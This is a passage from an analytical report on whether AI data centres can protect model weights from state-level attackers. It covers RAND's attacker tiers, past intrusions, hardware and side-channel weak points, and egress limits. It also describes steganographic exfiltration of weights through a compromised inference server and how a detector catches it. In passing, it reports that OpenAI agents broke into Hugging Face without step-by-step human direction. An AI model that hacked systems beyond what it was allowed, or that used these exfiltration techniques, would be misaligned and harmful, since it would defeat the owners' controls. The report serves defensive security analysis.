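| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or the insider's own access |
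| OC4 | 100, with skills including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and the power to intercept communications |
| OC5 | 1,000, with experience and expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state powers, with infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The budget covers only the operation itself, not the tools and access a state has already built up. RAND therefore warns against judging an attack by its full cost. A flaw in a web browser might cost a newcomer $500,000 to find or buy, but an intelligence service that already has one can use it again for much less.

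Few governments could afford the most expensive OC5 operations. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. That is less than the $1 billion ceiling for a single OC5 operation, although a government could spread that cost over several years. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

RAND scored every attack vector for each class of attacker from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. Nevo and colleagues give amateurs a 40–60% chance of making progress by tricking employees, and give criminal syndicates and every class above them more than 80%. They also estimate that syndicates have a 60–80% chance of finding and exploiting a single zero-day, so this skill is not limited to states.

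The gap between attacker tiers is wider for methods that require patience or state power. OC3 and OC4 attackers both have a 20–40% chance of getting into an air-gapped network, compared with 60–80% for OC5. The chance of successfully planting a trained agent among a company's job applicants is at most 20% for OC3, 40–60% for OC4 and more than 80% for OC5. Even OC5 attackers have only a 40–60% chance of succeeding with a side channel.

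OC3 gets the top score on 2 of the 38 vectors, OC4 on 9 and OC5 on 20. On nine vectors, OC3 gets the lowest score and OC5 gets a higher one. These include side channels, armed break-ins, planted employees and pressure on a company through its investors. RAND puts the number of such vectors at eight in one chapter and "about a dozen" in the summary, so the boundary is not exact. A company that has prepared only for criminals and its own staff may have little protection against any of these attacks.

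RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so these percentages are not the chances of stealing a model. A theft that took three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, would succeed about half the time. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with protection at SL1, plus any specific defence that the attack was meant to defeat. A well-defended frontier developer should do better. But each score is for a single operation, and a determined state could try more than once.

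### What each security level requires

RAND describes a sample system for each level, listing what it considers the minimum. SL1 consists largely of standard commercial products and the protection that cloud companies already provide. At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers, logs every sensitive use of them and tracks copies. The researchers who, according to Thiergart's 2025 talk, still had weights on their laptops were working below SL2.

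SL3 adds defences against insiders. Fewer employees can reach the weights, and they can do so only through software that makes copying difficult. The company also hires an elite outside team to look for weaknesses by attacking its systems. At SL4, the company isolates the weights' storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. It also uses confidential computing, which relies on hardware features to keep data encrypted in memory and shielded from the machine's operator.

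SL5 requires still more:

- a completely isolated network for storing the weights, except for copies that serve customers;
- measures against side channels, such as added noise and time delays;
- mathematical verification of key hardware;
- software and hardware made by the company itself or by an extremely reliable supplier;
- supervision of everyone who enters, with protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material;
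- a rule that security comes before keeping the service running.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because attackers have a stock of zero-days. If, for illustration, an attacker had an 80% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through two would be 64%, through four about 41% and through eight about 17%. These figures assume that the layers are independent, but one bribed administrator or compromised supplier could open several at once.

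Even with all this in place, RAND claims less for SL5 than for the other levels. It says SL1 to SL4 systems can "likely" thwart the corresponding attackers or most of their operations, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

In 2024, RAND judged that no company could achieve SL5, and that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. A model that answers customers' questions has to be connected somehow, so RAND recommended developing a device similar to a hardware security module, which holds a cryptographic key and uses it on request but never releases it. The new device would hold the model's weights and send out only its answers.

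RAND estimated that developing and installing the most critical measures might take five years, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. It was not sure that companies would start this work unless pressed to. It thought they could take most of the more urgent steps it recommended within about a year, such as moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

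The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether to limit access to a few dozen people or fewer, and about egress limits, which cap how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. Some called egress limits incredibly useful, but others said they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

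### What states are known to have done

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack on an isolated facility. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it. It used at least four zero-days. RAND also cites Yahoo News reports that the planners attacked five suppliers beforehand and set up several front companies to get a mechanic into the plant. The mechanic reportedly plugged a USB device into the control systems or an engineer's machine.

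The operation used software flaws, suppliers, human agents and physical access together against a single target, which matches RAND's description of an OC5 attack. It supports the estimate that a top-tier attacker would probably get into an air-gapped network. If the reports are accurate, it also shows how much preparation such a break-in can take.

The SolarWinds intrusion, discovered in 2020, reached many organisations through one supplier. Hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds's network management software, and customers installed the update. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, which later broke into Microsoft's corporate email. RAND lists Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, among those affected. The hackers explored only some of the networks where the update was installed. In some of these,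 they forged the digital tokens that cloud services accept as proof that a user has already logged in.

SolarWinds is weaker evidence about OC5 than Stuxnet. RAND estimates that OC4 attackers have a more than 80% chance of making progress through the services and equipment a company uses, so an intelligence service could have carried out the SolarWinds operation as part of its standard work. A state may therefore not need a top-priority effort to get inside an AI company's network.

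In the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion that the Safety Report mentions, hackers whom US officials linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens. They used it to forge tokens and get into email accounts at dozens of organisations. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to notice the intrusion. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, investigated and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented it. The board criticised the company's security culture and found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

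The board found that the attackers benefited from avoidable mistakes, so their success does not show that a state could defeat a company that avoided such mistakes. The findings are still worrying, because a company with Microsoft's resources lost one of its most sensitive secrets and could not determine how it was stolen. The owner of a stolen model might be in the same position.

Criminals may be able to steal such credentials too. In November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's software for building AI agents, according to Hackaday (2026). The attacker appears to have stolen a certificate and key for the internal service that signs and publishes Microsoft's packages. The malicious versions were available for about an hour and collected passwords and keys from the machines that ran them. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, who used a freely available hacking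 tool and let it report its progress to a public web address, which a careful intelligence service would be unlikely to do.

In the next case, the victim was a leading intelligence agency, the US National Security Agency (NSA). From 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's hacking tools, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. RAND cites reports that the NSA had discovered the flaw years before the public learned of it. After the leak, other attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and in NotPetya, which caused more than $10 billion in damage.

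Like model weights, the NSA's tools were valuable digital files that their owner meant to keep secret and could not recall once they were published. It is not publicly known how the Shadow Brokers got them, so the weak point could have been a network, an employee or a carelessly handled copy. The case shows that even an organisation with the skills of an OC5 attacker may fail to protect its own files.

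A Chinese hacking group obtained another NSA exploit, known as EpMe, and used it at least four years before anyone found out. Unlike the Shadow Brokers, the group had no reason to reveal what it had.

In the most recent case, in November 2026, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, found a breach of an unclassified system that analysts use to study news, social media and other public or commercial data. Hackaday, relaying reports by the New York Times, CNN and Nextgov, writes that the breach did not reach classified systems and that the agencies have resolved it. The breach reportedly affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency at the same time. No official has said whether the intruders took any data or who was responsible, but people familiar with the investigation say early signs point to China.

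Even if that is right, the intrusion was not necessarily a top-tier operation. The intruders are believed to have used ARTEX, a set of AI-driven attack tools. The security companies Okta and Permiso have tested ARTEX, so it is not a secret tool that only one state has. A government might still choose a common tool to hide its identity or to avoid exposing a better one. The classified systems apparently were not breached, which is consistent with separate networks helping, but nobody has said whether the intruders tried to reach them.

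### How far the cases carry over to AI data centres

These operations cannot show how often states succeed. Failed attempts rarely become public, and RAND looked specifically for successful cases, so attackers seem more successful than they are. But the best operations may never become public either. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had stayed secret. Nobody outside government can tell whether the missing failures or the missing successes distort the record more.

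The attackers also had different goals from a weight thief. Stuxnet had to carry a small program into the Natanz plant and damage machines there, without bringing out any large files. The hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service needed a key and then individual messages. A cryptographic key takes up a few kilobytes at most, roughly a billionth of the size of a trillion-weight model. An intruder who got into an AI data centre as skilfully as Stuxnet got into Natanz would still have to get the weights out.

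The large size of model weights does not protect them if a company leaves them where outsiders can reach them. In 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through a badly configured access link. Size also helps little if someone can carry a hard drive out of the building, which is why RAND's SL5 system includes strict rules on removing data, even for people with approved access. Size helps most when the weights are in a few places and the company measures all the data that leaves and limits it enough that a theft would take months or years.

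An attacker can also use small stolen secrets, such as keys, to reach large ones, such as model weights. A spy with a key like the one stolen from Microsoft might be able to pose as an employee with permission to handle the weights. Someone who had copied an encrypted model could also steal the key to it later. The thefts of keys are therefore good evidence that a state could get close to the weights, but much weaker evidence that it could get them out unnoticed.

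An AI data centre is in some respects harder to defend than Natanz was, because it has to answer millions of requests over the internet and depends on a lot of new software. RAND thought AI software was probably more vulnerable than older software because developers had built it quickly. Keeping a network isolated also takes constant effort. One of RAND's experts said that some Secret and Top Secret networks had about 300 unintended communications with the outside world a year.

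In other respects, protecting a data centre is easier than protecting an email service, which has to let thousands of people read and copy messages from anywhere. Customers of an AI model need only its answers, and most employees do not need to read the weights directly. A company can therefore put the weights behind an interface that does not release them. As far as the public accounts show, none of the organisations in these cases had an equivalent safeguard for the secrets it lost.

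These cases indicate that a top-tier attacker could very probably get into an AI company's ordinary office network and into many of its suppliers. It could probably also get some code or an agent into an isolated facility if it was willing to spend years trying. Whether it could then remove a complete model depends on defences that none of these operations tested.

### Expert judgement and later revisions

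RAND's scores fill this gap with expert opinion, and nobody can check whether attacks scored 4 really succeed 60–80% of the time. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed particularly about side channels and large stocks of zero-days, which are among the main reasons for treating states differently. The estimates are therefore least certain for the attackers who matter most to the Safety Report's claim about data centres.

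The method may also have influenced the answers. Experts who saw draft scores may have stayed close to them, and those who debated in workshops did not give fully independent opinions. RAND disregarded any claim that contradicted the evidence, such as that an attack was infeasible when several groups had already carried it out. This was sensible, but it probably raised some scores, because a known success can refute the view that an attack is impossible, while there is no comparable record of failures to refute the view that it is easy.

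RAND argues that its scores may instead be too low, because states keep their best methods secret and have often been years or decades ahead of public research. In support, it writes that most state-level intruders "persist for years before discovery", but the 2017 RAND study it cites measured how long zero-day software flaws stay secret, not how long intruders go undetected. Among the detected espionage intrusions that Mandiant investigated, the median time before discovery was about four months.

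RAND's 2026 follow-up does not overturn the 2024 findings, because it covers the theft of algorithmic know-how rather than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their framework as building on the one for weights, not replacing it. They identify 44 vectors for stealing know-how, compared with 38 for weights in 2024. Their participants rated human intelligence as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, who in 2024 had scored no more than 20% on any of the five human intelligence vectors. The difference is probably because an employee can give away an idea in conversation but not a trillion weights, so the higher rating is not a new estimate for weight theft.

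The 2024 scores are now dated, more because of events than because of later studies. RAND wrote that real attacks on AI systems were still scarce, and it said seven attack vectors were likely to change very rapidly, including the five that are specific to AI. Since then, criminals have reached unfinished models at Fireworks, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face without a human directing each step. RAND classifies attackers partly by the number of skilled people involved, and AI agents can now do some of those people's work. A small criminal group with capable agents might manage some of the hacking that RAND associated with OC4 in 2024, but it would still lack that class's legal cover, power to intercept communications and network of human spies.

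## What outside studies say about AI data centres today

Bengio and colleagues warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. They base this warning on three documents: a developer's account of its own safeguards, a policy study that drew on interviews with experts, and a report on an experiment in detecting model weights as they are being stolen. None of the three describes an attack on a working data centre, so the warning is a judgement, and its reliability depends on what the people who made it had seen.

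### The evidence behind the Safety Report's warning

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic meant them to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. In the same month, it changed its policy so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or any insider whom a state had compromised. The document supports the warning only indirectly, because it shows that a leading developer did not claim it could stop a state but does not show how far a state would get.

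Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, did take measurements, but on a narrower problem. They assume that an attacker who wants to send the weights out unnoticed already controls a server that answers customers' questions. The attacker hides the weights in the model's answers, a technique called steganography. For example, the server could choose between two equally natural words depending on whether the next digit of the stolen file is 0 or 1. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect the answers and reassemble the file.

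The defence relies on how a language model chooses each token. The model calculates a probability for every candidate, and a random number determines which one it uses. Software generates that number from a starting value called a seed, so a second, trusted server with the same model and seed can work out which token the first server should have chosen. If the first server has been choosing tokens to carry a hidden message, its output will not match the second server's results. The check also takes less computation, because a server can typically process finished text 3 to 10 times faster than it can write it.

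Uncompromised servers also sometimes produce different outputs from the same input, because small rounding differences between runs can change which token is chosen. An attacker can hide a little data among these differences. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much on four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. On the largest, their detector left the attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. By their calculation, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. They give the detector's false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

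The researchers did not test how easily an intruder could take over the server. The Safety Report can use their work mainly as evidence that, without such a check, an intruder who had already done so might need only a day to steal the weights. An intruder on 10,000 servers could take a small piece of the weights from each and finish even sooner, before anyone had time to react. The researchers, one of whom works at Anthropic, present their method as a step from RAND's SL3 towards SL4 and a basis for SL5, so they do not claim that it would stop a top-tier attacker.

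### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's findings

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), supports the warning most directly. It draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, and concludes that the data centres now being built are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. Like RAND's scores, this is expert opinion, though from people who know the hardware.

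The argument is partly economic, because a company that loses a model does not pay for the harm to national security or to its competitors, and so will probably spend too little on preventing the loss. Operators are also building very quickly, and including security in a new building is cheaper than adding it later. IAPS expects many of the new data centres to be outside the West, where energy and permits may be easier to get but attacks may also be easier.

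IAPS concentrates on attacks that it thinks defenders have neglected. These tend to be specific to AI hardware, to need a state's abilities, or to exploit weaknesses for which several suppliers share responsibility. It highlights side channels, tampering with equipment such as chips, cables, and cooling and power systems before installation, and the removal of weights by an intruder who has already got in. The intruder could send the weights out through the main network, the separate network administrators use to manage the machines, or a hidden channel.

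However, IAPS also calls weights "uniquely defensible" because, like RAND, it sees the size of the files as an advantage for the defender. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) agrees that large files are harder to steal but argues that compression can overcome the difficulty. In the paper's scenario, the thief controls a server and can read the unencrypted weights. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the data in ordinary-looking output.

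Compression can shorten a theft, as a rough calculation shows. With Rinberg and colleagues' detector in place, a terabyte would take about 200 days to steal. If the file stored each weight in two bytes, a thief who compressed this to half a byte, losing some accuracy, would need 50 days. A LoRA file a hundredth of the size of the original would take two days. Large files therefore help a defender who measures and limits outgoing data, but this advantage is smaller for small models and adapted versions of public ones.

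IAPS makes four recommendations to Western governments:

- develop a security standard for AI data centres, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against states;
- pay for neglected research, such as protecting AI chips against side channels and preventing the removal of weights;
- arrange for AI companies and governments to share information about attacks and near misses;
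- find out which components come from China and move their production to more trusted places.

The third would help with the problem of hidden thefts. IAPS suggests that the US government include AI data centres in its planned reporting rules for critical infrastructure. Officials would then have a better idea of how often intruders succeed, even if the reports stayed confidential.

### Gaps in the security standards

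Companies already follow many security standards, but these were written for other kinds of computing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares several of the most widely used ones with the needs of a data centre that has a single owner and trains frontier models. It found that the standards are effective in the settings they were designed for and that many parts still apply to AI data centres. They leave gaps where an AI data centre works differently.

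Conventional defences monitor traffic entering and leaving the building, but during AI training most traffic stays inside because thousands of chips constantly exchange results. The usual inspection tools may not keep up with the volume, and the networks connecting the chips have no points at which to inspect or block traffic. An intruder on this internal network might therefore go unnoticed for longer than in an ordinary office system.

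Developers save checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model, so that they can resume a long training run after a fault. A company might treat them as routine backups, and the Foundation also found that existing standards do not adequately cover who may read or change them. Responding to an attack is harder too, because isolating machines for an investigation wastes expensive computing time.

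These are gaps in written standards, and a careful company may do more than any standard requires. But the Foundation argues that such a company has to invent its own measures and has no established way to prove to customers or governments that they work. For now, the Foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to existing standards through "overlays", which adapt a general standard to a particular setting. Cyber Security News reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an overlay for high-performance computing, SP 800-234, on 4 May 2026.

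NIST has since produced a first draft of guidance specifically about AI data centres, SP 800-239, in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, the draft explains how such a data centre works and analyses threats including insiders, tampered firmware, flaws in AI chips, and customers who attack one another on shared machines. It also considers models that several data centres train together, because an attacker could intercept the traffic between the sites.

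NIST suggests measures such as continually checking every user and device, even those already inside the network. It also suggests giving each only the access it needs and having a person approve critical operations, and it discusses confidential computing. Compliance would be voluntary for private companies, though Wiley notes that government contracts have incorporated earlier NIST publications.

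NIST's draft leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain as a whole, and staff, which NIST plans to cover in a related project. RAND's list of attack vectors includes burglary, bribery and compromised suppliers, any of which a state could use to reach the weights. A data centre could follow the whole draft and still be exposed to these attacks. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026, so it may revise the draft.

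### Gladstone AI's site visit and interviews

The most alarming claims come from Harris and Harris (2025), whose *America's Superintelligence Project* describes a year-long investigation by their company, Gladstone AI. They interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, former state hackers, employees of leading AI companies and builders of data centres. In November 2024, they toured a data centre containing AI clusters with a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals.

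The authors wanted the US government to act quickly, and they withheld many details because their sources asked them to or because the details could help an attacker. As a result, outsiders can check some of the claims much more easily than others.

| Claim | What it rests on | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| An attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion data centre for more than six months | A former special forces operator's estimate of the cost, and the site security lead's estimate of the repair time | No, because the authors blacked out the method and the target |
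| The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70% of the world's server management chips | A market share figure | Yes, against industry data |
| An attacker can work out a small AI model's architecture from the power its hardware uses | A live demonstration to the authors | Partly, since other researchers could attempt the same thing |
| Some states may be able to extract weights directly through side channels | The authors' assessment, with the main reasons blacked out | No |
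| SL4 measures would take at least 18 months to two years to put in place | One unnamed AI security expert | Only as companies make progress |
| State hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models | Unnamed employees of AI companies | No |

Harris and Harris heard the last claim during an earlier investigation, which ran from 2022 to early 2024. If it is true, thefts of frontier models were common while the public record showed none. The claim is unconfirmed, and Harris and Harris do not identify the models, the companies or the thieves, so it does not contradict the Safety Report's statement.

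They write that later events justified the employees' concerns, citing the phishing messages to OpenAI's staff, the documents stolen from Google, and the key stolen from Microsoft. No one reported a stolen model in any of these cases. The employees may have had direct knowledge of other cases, or may have assumed that poor security must have led to theft. One of them repeated a joke that their company was the leading Chinese AI lab because "probably" everything it did was being spied on, which sounds more like suspicion than knowledge. The claim is a reason to think secret theft somewhat more likely, but it can't be counted as a confirmed theft.

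The interviews are more useful for judging how far companies were from SL5. A former Israeli intelligence hacker said that even people who understood computer security underestimated how hard it would be to reach. Another hacker said that existing clusters were not close and that AI companies had the money but lacked the right skills. Several experts thought SL5 would require new buildings. Intelligence officials also warned that states sometimes train or support criminal groups, so a defence designed only to stop criminals may face some of a state's methods.

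These opinions are from early 2025 or before, and companies may have improved their security since. But most agree with what RAND and IAPS heard from their own experts. This agreement is weaker evidence if the groups include the same people, and nobody can tell how far they overlap because so many interviewees are unnamed.

### Weak points in the hardware and the building

A server contains several smaller computers, and an attacker who controls one of them may be able to bypass the main machine's protection. One of these is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a chip on the server's main board that monitors temperature, power and memory errors. It keeps working when the server is off, and it can read the firmware, the built-in software that connects the hardware to the operating system. Ordinary security programs detect little of what happens at this level. A thief could also use a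 compromised BMC to get weights out, since administrators often reach BMCs through the separate management network that IAPS lists as a possible route for stolen weights.

There is evidence of attacks on this layer. In 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC software, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Cyber Security News mentions the listing in an article that promotes a firmware security company. CISA's list does not name victims, so it does not show that anyone used the flaw in an AI data centre. Foundation for American Innovation researchers still recommend treating the management network as one of the most sensitive parts of the site, because an intruder there could spread across a whole cluster.

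#### Accelerator firmware

AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, have their own firmware, as do the network cards and switches that connect them. The Foundation's 2026 analysis found that this firmware adds to the software a data centre has to trust, and that buyers have little power to demand better security because few companies make the equipment. The analysis compared standards with typical designs and did not test any particular chip.

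Harris and Harris worry that an attacker who got into a chip maker's network could alter the firmware before the chips were shipped, and that every customer would then install the altered version. They report no case of this happening to AI chips, but a lack of published cases is not very reassuring, because manufacturers keep their designs secret and, as IAPS notes, independent researchers find the hardware difficult to study.

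#### Side channels

In the live demonstration that Harris and Harris saw, the attacker reconstructed a small model's architecture using only a recording of how much power the hardware used while running it. This is one of the few concrete results from 2025 on side channels in AI hardware. Harris and Harris do not describe the equipment or say how close the attacker had to be.

That falls far short of stealing the weights, and many of RAND's experts thought side channels were too slow for that. Harris and Harris consider it plausible that some states can steal weights this way under certain conditions, but the public version of their report omits the main evidence. The more established concern, which RAND and IAPS share, is the theft of encryption keys.

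Defences include metal shielding, controlled zones around sensitive equipment, and fibre-optic cables, which give off less signal than copper. Harris and Harris say that builders must plan for many of these at the design stage. If so, a data centre that opened without them may remain exposed for as long as it operates.

#### Power and cooling

Small industrial computers control the pumps, fans and electrical equipment that keep an AI data centre running. Someone who damages these systems, or the transformers that supply the site, can stop thousands of chips without touching them. The former special forces operators who toured the data centre in 2024 quickly identified cheap ways to do this, but they gave estimates and did not try the attacks. One thought that simple additions to the site would block the cheapest attacks.

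Some of the damage would take a long time to repair because replacement parts are scarce. The site's security lead expected repairs to take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris add that many transformers contain Chinese-made components, which could hide a means of sabotage and might become harder to buy in a crisis.

### Theft and sabotage

The $20,000 attack on a cooling system is evidence of how easily someone could disable an AI data centre, but not of how easily they could steal model weights from it. The Safety Report's phrase "withstand attacks" could cover both kinds of attack, although Bengio and colleagues use it in a discussion of weight security.

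Unlike a thief, a saboteur can succeed without getting any data out, so the size of the weights and limits on outgoing traffic offer no protection against sabotage. A data centre that recovers quickly from power failures could still have its model stolen. A developer would notice an outage at once, whereas a thief would want the service to continue as normal. But a saboteur might also alter the training data or a checkpoint so that the finished model behaves badly, and the developer might not discover this for months.

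Even so, a single intrusion could serve both purposes. A compromised component could contain a hidden way in, which an attacker could use to spy or to cause damage. An intruder with access to a checkpoint could copy the model or corrupt it. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might first take what it needed to reproduce an advanced model, then disrupt the American company's further work. Harris and Harris did not report that this had happened.

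### What confidential computing protects

Encryption protects a file on a disk, but a chip ordinarily has to decrypt data before computing with it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by creating a protected area, often called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the rest of the machine cannot read. The data stays encrypted in memory outside the processor. The hardware can also issue a signed statement of which software it has loaded, so a model's owner can check the software before sending the key that decrypts the weights.

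This is useful when a developer rents machines, because a dishonest administrator at the cloud company, or a hacker who had taken control of the underlying system, should see only encrypted data. It should also keep one customer from reading another's memory. But the software inside the protected area needs decrypted data, so an attacker who takes control of that software may be able to read whatever it is working on.

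In November 2026, an attacker broke into a server at NEAR AI, a company that runs AI models for customers and offers a confidential mode. According to the company's incident report, quoted by the news site The Block, the attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, a freely available program for running language models, to run commands on the server. On 8 November, the attacker could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The company has not said that the attacker did so, and it found no sign of access to stored private chats or uploaded files.

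Other losses occurred outside the protected area. From the server, the attacker reached an internal system behind a retired chat feature and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The attacker also got into 18 customers' AI agents on an older system that did not use confidential computing, and could read their chat histories, settings and logs. Logs also exposed the keys of two more customers. The breach therefore partly involved old systems that the company had not yet shut down, a problem that encryption does not solve.

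The Block's report does not mention model weights. But software that answers requests also has to use the weights, so an attacker in the same position at a frontier developer might have been able to read them. Rinberg and colleagues assume an attacker in roughly this position at the start of their experiment. The attacker would still have to get the weights out, and confidential computing would not prevent that if the software inside the protected area could send data outside.

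NEAR AI said afterwards that it would examine its model-running software as rigorously as the enclave. That is a large task, because even the most advanced systems of this kind depend on dozens of components, and a compromise of any one of them can expose the weights, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. Confidential computing removes a developer's need to trust the cloud company's staff and much of its software, but a state with a stock of zero-days may still be able to compromise one of the remaining components.

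Many companies run the same open-source programs to serve models, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one program can try it against all the companies that use it. Anyone can inspect these programs for flaws, which helps defenders as well as attackers. NEAR AI repaired the flaw on all its servers. Nobody has publicly established who the attacker was, so it is unclear whether finding the flaw took a state's resources.

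### Whether anyone has tested a data centre against a state-level team

There appears to be no published test in which a state-level team attacked a working AI data centre. The Gladstone tour comes closest, because people with experience of such operations inspected a real site and described how they would attack it. An inspection can reveal weak points, but not whether an attacker would get past the guards, alarms and staff, or whether anyone would notice several terabytes of data leaving. The Safety Report's wording, "may be unable", is about as strong as this evidence allows.

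Governments may have run such tests and classified the results. A company that commissioned one and failed would have little reason to publish the results, and even a company that passed might not want to describe its defences.

Harris and Harris suggest starting much smaller, with a single AI chip or a group of eight and a simulated network around it. Specialists could attack it, the builders could fix the flaws they found, and both could then move on to a larger version. This would be quick and fairly cheap, and it could reveal flaws in chips and firmware, but it would show little about bribed employees, compromised suppliers or the building.

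A test on a full data centre would also have limits, because a hired team has to obey the law and may have only weeks, while a top-tier attacker faces neither constraint. If the team got the weights out, that would be strong evidence that a state could do the same, but even if the team failed, a state might still succeed.

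## What developers say about their own defences

Nobody has published a test of an AI data centre against a state-level team, so outsiders have to rely largely on what developers say about their own defences. These statements differ in strength. A commitment is a company's promise to protect its models in some way, often only once they reach a certain level of ability. A claim of compliance is the company's statement that it has kept the promise. An independent audit gives an outsider's view of whether that claim is true, though the auditor may have checked only part of it.

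Of developers' statements about their defences, commitments are the easiest to find. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an August 2024 comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that developers promised in every policy it studied to secure the weights of more dangerous models against "increasingly sophisticated adversaries". That phrase could cover only criminal gangs or also top-tier attackers, so readers learn little from the promise until the company names the attackers it means. Anthropic has named them, while OpenAI has mostly described its controls.

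### Whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers

ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is a level on Anthropic's own scale and is different from RAND's SL3. It has a deployment standard, which limits what customers can get a model to do, and a security standard, which protects the weights. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to apply both to any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied both standards as a precaution and kept the option of withdrawing them.

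The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state-sponsored groups that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups that have similar resources and can build new attacks from zero-days. In RAND's terms, Anthropic claimed to stop most OC3 attackers, but not targeted state operations at OC4 or OC5.

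Anthropic's stated reason for excluding states was that it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not much increase their ability to do harm. It did not cite the difficulty of stopping them. The reason is plausible for the weapons that trigger ASL-3, since a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps beginners. It is less convincing for other uses, since a state might want a stolen model for hacking or for speeding up its own AI research. A state might also pass the model on to someone the standard does cover.

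Anthropic classifies insiders by their access to the systems that process weights, not by their skill. A "basic" insider has no permanent or temporary access. A "sophisticated" insider has permanent access or can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer can count as sophisticated. The standard does not cover theft by sophisticated insiders or by any insider whom a state has compromised.

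Employees with authorised access to a model's weights are the people best placed to copy them. Linwei Ding had authorised access to the Google documents he took, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard would not cover an employee with similar access to weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as outside attackers, so ASL-3 comes close to it against outsiders but is weaker against insiders.

### The controls

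Anthropic reported adding more than 100 controls, some of which also hinder attackers it does not claim to stop. Two-party control is the most relevant to insiders. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A dishonest employee, or a hacker who took over one account, would still need that approval. Two employees working together could get access, as could one who gave a convincing false reason.

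Other controls protect the machines and software around the weights. Employees' computers run only approved programs, which Anthropic says helps block less sophisticated malicious software. Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and each change must carry a cryptographic signature. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Anthropic also sets up decoy systems to expose intruders and requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls.

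The company admitted the work was unfinished. Its next steps included reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. It did not say how many there were, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it followed its written rules in practice.

### What an egress limit can do

Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data (egress limits) as more experimental than its other controls, and in May 2025 it called them preliminary. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough that an intruder would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being noticed, even after compromising much of its other security.

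The thief of a two-terabyte model has to send 16 trillion bits. That takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 185 days at one megabit (a million bits) per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full model, 2 terabytes | Model compressed to a quarter, 500 gigabytes | LoRA file, 20 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 2.7 minutes |
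| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 1.9 days |

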